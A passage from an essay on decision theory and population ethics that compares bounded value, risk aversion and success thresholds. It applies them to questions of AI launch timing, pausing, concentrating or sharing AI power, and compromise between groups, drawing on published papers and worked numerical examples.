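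Few people who refuse the gamble are thinking about 4,600 star systems. MacAskill and Assadi also report straw polls in which people generally wouldn't accept a 50% risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Their refusal may show only that they didn't want to die, even though it looks like evidence of an upper limit on the value of a life.

A more theoretical argument for a ceiling is that it prevents fanaticism. If the ceiling is 1, a gamble that succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise yields nothing is worth at most *p*. A certain future worth 0.3 therefore beats every gamble with less than a 30% chance of success, whatever the prize. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, for people who maximize expected value, only a ceiling prevents fanaticism. Without a ceiling, for any probability *p* there is some prize more than 1/*p* times as good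 as the certain payoff, so the gamble has the higher expected value.

An upper limit on value also keeps the expected value of the St. Petersburg game finite. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 2 well-used star systems, heads on the second pays 4, heads on the third pays 8, and so on. Each possible result adds one star system to the expected payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected payout is infinite. If value is proportional to star systems, the game is better than a guarantee of any finite number of them. If value has an upper limit, with k = 1,000, the game is only as good as a guarantee of about ten.

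A ceiling also lets us compare the original game with a variation called the Petrograd game, which always yields one more star system. The Petrograd game is obviously better, but without a ceiling both games have infinite expected value, so expected value can't rank one above the other. With k = 1,000, the Petrograd game is as good as getting about eleven star systems for certain, exactly one more than the original.

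However, physical limits also keep the expected payout of the original game low. If no prize can exceed the 10²² systems within reach, the expected payout is only about 74 systems, even when value is proportional to resources. An upper limit on value is essential only if there is some chance that the universe has far more usable resources than physicists now think.

### A limit on goodness or caution about it

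People might refuse to gamble with common-sense utopia because they think goodness has a ceiling, so nothing could be much better. Or they might think that a galaxy of utopias would be vastly better, but be risk-averse about goodness and hold that nobody should take such a risk to get it.

One person could use V = 1 − e^(−n/k), where n is the number of star systems, as a measure of how good a future is. Another could hold that goodness is n itself, and use the same formula as a utility function for choosing between gambles, much as economists give each extra dollar less weight. The two would accept and refuse the same gambles, but they could judge the same outcome very differently. Suppose a civilization with 10¹⁵ star systems learns that it could safely have had every star system. With k = 1,000, the first person would say that it had missed practically nothing, while the second would say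 that it had missed 99.99999% of the good it could have done.

Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that a utility function can give extra value less and less weight and still support fanatical gambles, as long as it has no upper bound. The logarithmic formula log₁₀(1 + *n*), which made the first star systems count for so much, is an example. It gives nine star systems a value of 1. Under this formula, a 0.1% chance of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ systems would be better than a guarantee of nine. That gamble is ruled out only because the universe has too few stars.

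The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different theory of risk aversion, which adjusts the probabilities as well as the prizes. For example, a cautious person might square the chance of winning, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. The prize must then be larger to justify the gamble, but one more than a trillion times as good as the certain payoff would still be worth pursuing. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that on Buchak's theory even extreme risk aversion does not prevent recklessness. Only a bound on utility does, and in her theory that bound is more naturally read as a limit on how good outcomes can be.

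### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

If value levels off as wellbeing accumulates, the value of helping someone today depends on how much wellbeing there is, or has been, everywhere else. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. An upper limit on value can imply that doing so would be trivial just because distant parts of the universe were once full of happiness, which is absurd.

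Wellbeing elsewhere in the universe can even reverse the choice between two plans without changing either plan. Suppose value follows a different curve, V = T ÷ (T + k), where T is the total wellbeing in the universe. A safe plan adds k to the total for certain, and a risky plan has a 40% chance of adding so much that V practically reaches 1. If the rest of the universe is empty, the safe plan is worth 0.5 and the risky one 0.4. If the rest of the universe already contains 10k, V starts at 0.909. The safe plan then adds less than 0.008 and the risky one adds 0.036, so the risky one is better.

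The exponential curve avoids this problem when the background value is known. A known background of B multiplies the gain from every option by the same factor, e^(−B/k), so their ranking stays the same. But nobody knows how much wellbeing there is in distant galaxies, and the problem returns under uncertainty. Suppose one plan would create an enormous number of lives, but only if a distant galaxy is already full of happy people. Another plan has a much smaller chance of creating far fewer lives, but only if that galaxy is empty. With a low enough upper limit, the second plan can be better, even if the first creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

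This looks like a decisive reason to prefer unbounded value, which just adds up what happens in each place. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that it isn't, because fanatical views also have to let distant events matter. Wilkinson gives a short version of the proof. Toss a coin. The heads gamble pays a St. Petersburg prize if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the tails gamble does the reverse. They offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. Now suppose that the population of a distant galaxy depends on the same coin and the same later tosses, and always matches the prize of the heads gamble. The combined totals are:

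| Probability | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads gamble plus distant galaxy | 0 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Tails gamble plus distant galaxy | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

The tails gamble is now clearly better, although we can't affect the distant galaxy.

The problem with a ceiling is more serious, because a ceiling gives strange results even in gambles with two or three possible prizes, while the proof against fanatical views needs a gamble with infinitely many. A defender of unbounded value could say that distant events are irrelevant whenever the number of possible outcomes is finite. Russell finds this consistent but doubts that it is well motivated, since the obvious reason for ignoring distant events also applies to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

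Russell also describes a bounded view on which distant events never affect how much nearby events matter. It caps the value of the nearby and distant parts of the world separately, then adds the two values. Once the distant part is near its cap, no improvement there can make up for a large loss nearby. The view also implies that moving a happy population from a region near its cap to an empty one would make the world better, even if nobody's life changed.

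If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies had its own ceiling, value would level off within each galaxy but still add up across galaxies. The reader's 4,000 galaxies would again provide 0.00002% of possible value.

### When the background is very large

MacAskill and Assadi argue that an upper limit on value may make little practical difference. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of wellbeing, people can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Someone who believes in a limit should then act much like someone who doesn't.

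Whether this works depends on the shape of the curve. V = T ÷ (T + k) bends less and less as the total grows, so a large background makes it nearly straight. But 1 − e^(−T/k) bends just as sharply, relative to its slope, at every point. If k is 1,000 star systems, the second thousand systems humanity settles will add only 37% as much value as the first thousand, regardless of how many happy aliens exist. The hyperbolic tangent, which MacAskill and Assadi use to illustrate a ceiling, behaves almost the same way near its upper limit.

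The argument has firmer support for a different family of views. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study theories on which the value of a world isn't just the sum of what each life contributes. One is average utilitarianism, which cares about average welfare. Others multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. If a background population of Z people has an average welfare of c, adding n people with an average of w changes the overall average by

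n(w − c) ÷ (Z + n)

Adding n lives to a background population of Z changes average welfare by an amount nearly proportional to n, as long as n is much smaller than Z. In a large enough world, even someone who values only average welfare therefore acts as if each new life contributed a fixed amount, equal to how far its welfare is above or below the background average. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for the theories with a capped population size.

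They also estimate the size of the background, conservatively counting at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the dinosaurs died out and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over 500 million years. They then ask how much welfare ten billion living people should give up to avert a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, each twice as good as theirs. If present lives have a welfare of 1 unit and there is no background, an averager would give up 0.02 units per person to lower the risk by one percentage point. With a background of 10¹³ lives at a welfare of zero, each percentage point is worth 2,000 times as much. With 10²⁰ such lives, it is worth ten million times as much, which is almost exactly what a view that adds up lives would imply.

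These theorems do not cover V = f(total wellbeing). The background affects the world's position on that curve through its total wellbeing, not the number of lives in it, so the number of animals may matter little. Tarsney and Thomas think the average small animal's welfare is probably close to zero. If it is exactly zero, adding 10²⁰ small animals leaves the world at the same point on the curve. Advanced alien civilizations could move it a long way, but nobody knows whether they exist or whether their members are happy.

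People who believe in a ceiling could count only what their choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that it is hard to see why improving that part of the universe should count in favor of an act that makes the universe as a whole worse. They also construct a case in which two people hold the same average view, restricted in this way, and have the same information, but choose at different times and produce a result that both consider worse than one they could have had.

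### What else a ceiling costs

The ceiling also makes people extremely cautious about ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas offer a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives ten billion years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. The second seems far better. But if k is 100 million years, the value of ten billion happy years is within 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the ceiling, so the extra second of misery outweighs the extra 10⁸⁰ years by a factor of about 10²⁸. A ceiling was supposed to help with tiny probabilities, but this case involves none.

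An upper limit on value can even favor acting on an unlikely possibility. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that past generations were happy too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose the official history is 99.9% likely to be right and puts total wellbeing at 20k, whereas the total is zero if the conspiracy is real. An additional benefit then counts only 1/485,000,000 as much if the official history is right as it does if the conspiracy is real. Giving 10,000 people a small benefit only if the conspiracy is real would be about five times as good as giving a billion people the same benefit only if it isn't.

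This adds to their earlier conclusion that every consistent way of ranking gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A ceiling on value is the most natural form of timidity. It protects against St. Petersburg games and the pursuit of infinite payoffs, but it requires strange judgments about coin tosses, conspiracies and distant galaxies. Those judgments don't prove that value has no ceiling, because the alternatives also have strange implications.

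Moral uncertainty may also remove the protection. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that value has a ceiling and 1% sure that it is unbounded. If she combines the two theories by maximizing expected utility, and never goes against a preference common to both, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. A sum with one unbounded part is unbounded, so she has to be reckless. She can avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, but then she ignores her doubts. Averaging shares of possible value also keeps the total finite. If k is 10⁸ on the bounded theory and value is proportional to resources on the other, the reader's future has a 99% share, and all the remaining galaxies add one percentage point.

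### Does a ceiling separate good futures from bad ones?

A low ceiling seems to support Dichotomy, the claim that likely futures cluster near zero or near one high value. If almost any surviving civilization comes close to the ceiling, the main question is whether humanity survives. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the ceiling would have to fall in a relatively small range, low enough for most surviving futures to approach it but high enough that the world hasn't already reached it, because otherwise there would be little left to lose.

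How narrow that range is depends on what else exists. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so even at a century of happy life each, they have had no more than 10¹³ happy years in total. Common-sense utopia would produce 10²¹ in ten billion years. A k between 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10²⁰ happy years would put humanity's past at 10% of the ceiling or less and common-sense utopia at 99% or more. That range spans six orders of magnitude, which is not especially narrow. But if aliens anywhere have already had one such utopia, the universe is at 99% of the ceiling without us, and everything humanity could ever do would add at most one percentage point.

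A ceiling also makes it less important how rival groups divide the galaxies, as long as the groups that produce nothing good also produce nothing bad. With k = 10⁸, one group with a millionth of the star systems could reach the ceiling alone. If other groups fill their galaxies with suffering, the result depends on whether badness has a limit too.

### Hells without a floor

To argue that it doesn't, MacAskill and Assadi describe common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or create a powerful technology. The technology has a probability *p* of bringing civilization to a painless end before the suffering starts, and otherwise makes the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, she should create it only when

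10 × (1 − *p*) < 1

which means that *p* has to be above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as *p* below 0.1, which would be right if *p* were the chance of the larger hell.) Someone who thinks the larger hell is hardly worse would create the technology for a much smaller chance of escape. That seems wrong, and however bad a hell is, it seems that making it much bigger could always make it twice as bad.

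The exponential formula can't simply be extended below zero, because it would make a hell of size 10k almost 13,000 times as bad as one of size k. Suppose instead that each star system filled with suffering subtracts 1/k from the total value. The ceiling is 1, and a hell that used all 10²² systems would have a value of −10²²/k. Even if every other future reached the ceiling, humanity's survival would have negative expected value if the probability of that hell exceeded about k/10²². This threshold is one in 100 trillion if k = 10⁸, and one in 10¹⁹ if k = 1,000, the largest k consistent with the intuition about common-sense utopia.

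MacAskill and Assadi, who treat common-sense utopia as close to the ceiling, arrive at one in 10²². Soares gave Strong Dystopia a probability of approximately zero, but nobody can be confident that it is as low as one in 10²². On this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things people could do. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for the ceiling, not as advice. It also defeats the purpose of having a ceiling, because a tiny probability of an enormous outcome again outweighs everything else.

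The value of a future with both happiness and suffering depends on whether we subtract the suffering before or after applying the ceiling. Suppose good lives fill 31% of the star systems and miserable lives fill 1%. With k = 10⁸, subtracting first leaves a net 30%, which makes the future practically perfect even though 10²⁰ star systems are full of misery. Capping the good first leaves at most 1 unit of good and a trillion units of bad, which makes the future far worse than extinction. The formula V = f(total wellbeing) subtracts first. MacAskill and Assadi seem to assume that the good is capped first when they say that a civilization in which some groups produce bad things would probably have negative value overall.

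A floor prevents these enormous negative numbers, but Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even less plausible than one on goodness, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. A floor also justifies reckless gambles with hells. If the negative side of the curve mirrors the positive side, a guaranteed hell in 500 million star systems has a value of −0.993, while a 99% chance of hell in all 10²² systems and a 1% chance of nothing has a value of −0.99. The gamble is therefore better, even though it would almost certainly make the hell 20 trillion times as large.

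A lower floor would be a compromise. If the floor were a thousand times as far from zero as the ceiling, survival would have negative expected value only if the worst futures were more likely than roughly one in 1,000. But people would still have to accept gambles like this one when the hells involved were large enough to be near the new floor.

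## What each standard implies for taking risks with AI

Someone who cares only whether the future counts as a success can choose between risky AI strategies by picking the one most likely to reach the threshold. Yudkowsky hasn't proposed this rule, since his 20% only defines the terms of a bet. But it is the obvious way to act on the threshold view, and it can lead to very different choices than maximizing expected value or believing in a low ceiling would.

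The table uses made-up numbers to compare three strategies, each of which yields nothing if it fails. The last column assumes a value curve that is practically flat once a civilization uses 1% of the accessible star systems well.

| Strategy | Chance of working | Share if it works | Expected share | Chance of reaching 20% | Chance of reaching 10% | Expected value with a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
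| A | 30% | 100% | **30%** | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 15% | 13.5% | 0% | **90%** | **90%** |
| C | 60% | 22% | 13.2% | **60%** | 60% | 60% |

Someone who maximizes expected value chooses A. Someone who uses a 20% threshold chooses C, and someone who uses a 10% threshold or a low ceiling chooses B.

C can rank first only if the curve relating value to resources gets steeper somewhere, as it does with a jump at 20%. B is one and a half times as likely to work as C, and C's share is slightly less than one and a half times B's. B therefore has the higher expected value if value is proportional to resources, and its advantage grows if each additional unit of resources adds less value than the last.

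The choice between A and B depends on how soon value levels off. With the exponential curve from the discussion of bounded value, B overtakes A once *k* is below about 41% of the accessible systems, so a fairly gentle bend in the curve is enough to favor B.

The threshold rule is also sensitive to errors of three percentage points, and nobody can estimate the value of a future that precisely. If C would achieve only 19%, neither B nor C could reach 20%, and the best strategy under the rule would be A, despite its 70% chance of losing everything.

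The rule is reckless just below the threshold, since it favors trading a guaranteed 19% future for even a 1% chance of a 20% one. A football team takes a similar gamble when it is a goal down in the last minute and sends its goalkeeper forward. That makes sense for the team because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, but people in a 19% future have a great deal to lose.

Under the threshold rule, improvements above the threshold don't count. Suppose a fourth strategy has a 59% chance of the best achievable future. The rule still ranks C higher because C has a 60% chance of reaching the threshold, even though the fourth strategy has more than four times the expected value. Using expected value to break ties wouldn't change this, since the probabilities aren't tied.

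### How long to delay advanced AI

Bostrom used expected value to estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, waiting 10 million would lose about 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-point rise in the chance of losing it all. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion lost per year of delay, a percentage point would be worth about 50 million years.

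The estimate assumes that future people count as much as present ones and that value adds up without a ceiling. It also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the wait, which is much less plausible over millions of years. If civilization faces a 0.1% risk of extinction per century from other causes, a delay of about 1,000 years offsets the whole percentage point, and at 20% per century a delay of four and a half years is enough.

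The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much such background risk matters. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

or only four centuries' worth if *r* is 20%, compared with 999 if *r* is 0.1%. Halving the risk in this century alone is worth half a century of human life in either case. Pessimists about extinction usually think that their pessimism makes preventing it more urgent. In this model it doesn't, because the people they save will probably die out soon anyway.

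Thorstad then makes the assumptions more generous. If the value of each century grows as the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20%. Separately, if people could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, starting from 20%, they would gain only five-ninths of the present century's value.

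The pessimist's case for reducing risk is much stronger under the hypothesis that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 200 centuries, 2,000 times as much as in the simplest model. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a drop. People who expect superintelligence to prevent wars and engineered pandemics rely on a version of this hypothesis, which gives them a reason to build AI carefully but also a reason not to delay it indefinitely.

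Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs these two reasons against each other. Suppose civilization faces a yearly risk *h* until it launches superintelligence, and safety work lowers the risk of the launch at a rate *r* per year (a new use of the letter). If a successful launch ends the background danger, the best time to launch is when the remaining AI risk is

*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

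If the background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable AI risk, *p*, is about 0.9%. If AI risk starts at 20%, humanity should wait 29 years for it to fall to that level. With different figures the acceptable risk can be higher, and Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

If waiting affects only the chance of survival, the choice of standard makes little difference, because the launch date with the highest chance of survival also has the highest expected value and the highest chance of reaching any threshold. The standards lead to different choices when waiting also changes how good the surviving future would be. B and C could be the same AI project with two launch dates. The extra years let people agree on better plans but expose them to other dangers. Expected value is almost the same for both dates, but someone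 with a 20% threshold would insist on waiting, accepting a 30-point higher chance of losing everything in exchange for 7 points of value.

If the ceiling on value is so low that a civilization can come close to it in one star system, launching superintelligence could be pointless. The civilization may not need superintelligence to get that far, and it has hardly any reason to accept a 5% risk to reach other galaxies. It should still take the risk if it is more than 5% likely to die out without AI.

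### Timing for people alive now

For existing people, the background danger is their own death, which is far more likely in any given year than human extinction. Bostrom extends his model of their life expectancy to ask when, as well as whether, they should want superintelligence. In the model, they face a 2.5% yearly risk of death before the launch and about 0.07% after a successful one. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait only eight months and launch when the risk is 18.6%. Under the same assumptions about safety progress, the calculation for civilization as a whole gave a wait of 29 years and a launch risk of 0.9%.

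The table shows Bostrom's best delays when safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row before it.

| Assumptions | Initial AI risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
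| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years of good life count for less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

Even with the last set of assumptions, people would launch at a risk of 18% to 22%. Delays are longest when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow but still useful. Fast safety work is soon finished, and waiting usually has little benefit when the work achieves almost nothing.

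The best time to pause is probably after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after that point, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rate drops to 5%. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the launch date should depend on the results instead of being fixed in advance.

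The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off would usually favor an earlier launch. A sufficiency view of lifespan would favor a significantly later one. If about seventy years are enough for anyone, centuries of extra life add little, and an early launch mainly threatens young people who haven't had their seventy.

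Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that extra years at ninety seem unappealing mostly when they come with pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Many old people value extra years even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

People don't always want what the model implies is best for them. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. At 58, he has fewer years left than the model's average, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

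A more basic problem is that the model treats a risk to everyone like the certain death of some people. Bostrom notes that the AI risk can also represent the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97 people out of every hundred and gives the other three 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have had, so the launch would pass the go/no-go model's test, but almost nobody would approve it. A defender could say that killing people for the benefit of others is wrong for reasons a life-expectancy model leaves out, but most people exposed to a risky launch won't have agreed to it either.

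### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs but has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. Judging by what people pay to avoid danger, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer. They should switch the AI off when it reaches ten, because the yearly growth of 10% is ten times the yearly risk of 1%.

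How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. If each doubling adds the same amount of utility, as with a logarithm, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(*c*) years of consumption. This reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility has an upper limit, as with 7 − 1/*c*, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, and people shouldn't switch it on under either assumption about utility.

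Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble at launch. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction. A higher curvature means extra consumption loses value faster. Curvatures of 1.01 and 2 correspond closely to the two formulas above.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
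| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 7.1% is half of one-seventh. With a curvature of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth isn't worth more than a one-in-seven chance of death. But the economy would grow by 2% a year even without AI, and with Jones's discounting this halves the gain from AI.

Longer lives aren't subject to the same limit, because they add years rather than making each year richer. If successful AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises to between 26% and 30%, even with the more cautious curves.

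Caring more about the distant future can make the acceptable risk much higher. It rises to about 91% in one of Jones's calculations, which combines a singularity with the lower death rate. If the death rate falls and the birth rate stays the same, the population grows faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future values that growth very highly. But the cosmic endowment can support only so many people at once. If it is full, longer lives may just mean fewer births, which would add little to the total happiness. When AI doesn't reduce the death rate, caring more about the future instead lowers the acceptable risk, to 3.1% for a curvature of 2 and 0.9% for a curvature of 3.

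Jones's upper limit applies to one person's utility at one time, not to the value of the whole future, and the numbers of people and years still count in full. If total value had a low ceiling, the gains from longer lives would shrink too.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans and assume that one such system permanently takes over. Either the system shares humanity's goals and creates abundance, or people die, immediately or later. A planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion would spend heavily on safety and would often prefer never to build such an AI if some risk of extinction remained. This preference can reverse only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

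Leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have reportedly put the probability of human extinction at about 10–25%. Under Jones's two more cautious curves, a gamble with those odds would be unacceptable if AI offered only wealth, but acceptable if it also halved the death rate. The decision could therefore depend more on medicine than on economic growth, and the gamble would be easier to justify if there were no safer way to get the medicine.

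Jones's calculations leave out the option of making AI safer first. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. Houlden later found that an error in his code had made it settle on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected model, pausing is the best choice in some cases. The error is a reason to be cautious about exact figures from any of these models.

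### One project or several

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that if one country or coalition had a large lead in advanced AI, it could slow down at the most dangerous moment and still stay ahead. But whoever controls superintelligence might become something like a world government, so a single AI project could also lead to a permanent autocracy.

Suppose each project has a 40% chance of using its resources as well as possible and otherwise produces nothing of value. One project could control all the resources, or four independent projects could control a quarter each.

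| Standard | One project | Four projects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of reaching 20% | 40% | 87% |
| Chance of reaching 50% | 40% | 52% |
| Chance of reaching 95% | 40% | 3% |
| Expected value with a low ceiling | 40% | 87% |

Sharing power among four projects has the same expected value as concentrating it in one. People with a 20% threshold or a low ceiling should share power, since one good project out of four is enough. Anyone who demands something like Strong Utopia should concentrate it, because if power were shared, all four projects would have to succeed.

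Competition between four projects might also make an accident more likely. Someone with a 20% threshold would accept up to a 54% chance that the race destroyed everyone before preferring a single project. At that level of risk, the expected share would fall from 40% to about 18%. So someone who follows the threshold rule can favor sharing power for good reasons and still greatly underestimate the danger of a race.

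In a related argument, Forethought tells governments that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. For someone who values each slice equally, the two are equally good. The argument works because citizens who already have everything they need gain little from the last fifth of the universe, so it won't persuade a leader who wants as many galaxies as possible.

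Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses expected value to argue against seeking power for oneself out of pessimism about other people's values. Someone who thinks almost everyone else would waste the future may conclude that the only way to reach a high threshold is to take control. Suppose she has a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be under her sole control. If she manages to increase her power a hundredfold, she raises that figure to only about a millionth.

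If different people would instead reach similar values after reflection, she could do more good by helping everyone survive or make better decisions. If a surviving future would be worth 10% of its potential, she would only need to raise the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 to add a millionth of possible value. Since her actions matter more in this case, Forethought thinks she should mostly act as if people would reach similar values. Someone with a high threshold can't use this reply in the same form, because small improvements in the average don't count for her unless they also make reaching the threshold more likely.

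How people share power matters as well as how many have it. Negotiators could agree that a joint AI project, or the rules for owning other star systems, will expire unless the parties renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with an interim agreement and started negotiating a permanent one five years later. Making the first agreement temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. For someone who maximizes expected value, a temporary arrangement that achieves 15% of possible value could be much better than a permanent one, since people could still improve it.

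### Settling for a compromise

Groups with different values can divide the future peacefully or compete for all of it. Suppose two equally powerful groups each consider the other's use of galaxies worthless. A peaceful division guarantees each group 50% of possible value on its own scale. Competition gives each a 45% chance of getting everything, with a 10% chance that both get nothing.

Each group has a higher expected value if it compromises, so a group that maximizes expected value would compromise. A group with a 20% threshold would also compromise, but one with a 60% threshold would compete, because compromise would give it only half of the possible value. A high threshold can therefore lead a group to go to war over a division that would otherwise be acceptable.

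A 20% threshold has the same problem when more groups are involved. Five groups sharing the galaxies equally would each get exactly 20%, but six would each get less than 17%, and a group with a 20% threshold would then prefer even a tiny chance of taking everything. Someone who measures value by CEV might avoid this, since a division that every group considers poor could still achieve a large share of what humanity as a whole would want.

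Groups can often do better than dividing resources equally. Hedonists and people who value wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise, so that both groups get most of what they want from the same resources. Small differences can be harder to resolve than large ones. Two religions that each want every galaxy used to worship their own god have little to trade with each other, but either could make a deal with environmentalists who care mainly about preserving planets.

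The timing of negotiations may also matter. Many people today could satisfy their most important wishes with a small share of future wealth, and might let others have the rest. Once they are rich enough to have met those wishes, they may want as many additional galaxies as possible, which would make a deal harder to reach. This is a reason to negotiate early, although people will then know less about what they are giving up.

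Threats could ruin an otherwise good compromise. A group that doesn't care about animals might threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless another group hands over some of its galaxies. If suffering counts 30 times as much as happiness, and groups spend 3% of all resources on carrying out such threats, the suffering cancels 90 of the 97 percentage points of value that the other resources could produce, leaving at most 7% of possible value. The future would fall below a 20% threshold even though people had used nearly all resources perfectly. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth large sacrifices, but warns that a legal system that prevented them might not be acceptable to everyone.

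### When caution favors extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that any attempt to secure a long, happy future for humanity also raises the chance of a long, miserable one, because it has to make a long future more likely. Someone who maximizes expected value can accept this if the chance of the happy future rises by more, but someone who is risk-averse may not.

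For example, suppose survival leads to a happy future worth 100 with a probability of 70% and a miserable one worth −100 with a probability of 30%. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40, so survival is clearly better. But a cautious person could use a rule like Buchak's, which starts from the worst outcome and squares the chance of getting the better one. Survival is then worth

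−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

which is slightly worse than extinction. With this rule, survival is better only if the chance of a happy future is above about 71%.

*Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, a later paper by Pettigrew, shows that, given the same probabilities and utilities, a risk-averse theory can recommend hastening extinction while expected-value maximization recommends delaying it. Pettigrew also argues that morality requires people to be risk-averse. He expects many readers to see the conclusion about extinction as proof that something is wrong with the underlying view of morality or value, but is himself agnostic.

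One argument for so much caution is that reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, and a choice that affects everyone should give extra weight to the most cautious. Critics reply that people needn't consider others' attitudes to risk at all. The argument is especially weak for future people, because if extinction came sooner, the people whose caution the argument is meant to respect would never exist.

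Even a very cautious person has better options than extinction. If survivors in the example could work for a century and lower the chance of misery from 30% to 20%, the same rule would value survival at −100 + 0.8² × 200, or 28. Extinction would prevent that work. An attempt to cause extinction could also fail and leave behind the miserable world it was meant to prevent.

Someone following the threshold rule would never choose extinction over an option with any chance of success, but they would treat extinction and anything worse as equally bad. They would choose a 60% chance of success with a 40% chance of permanent misery for everyone over a 59% chance of success with a 41% chance of painless extinction. Yudkowsky's condition about existing people doesn't change this, because both bad outcomes already count as failures.
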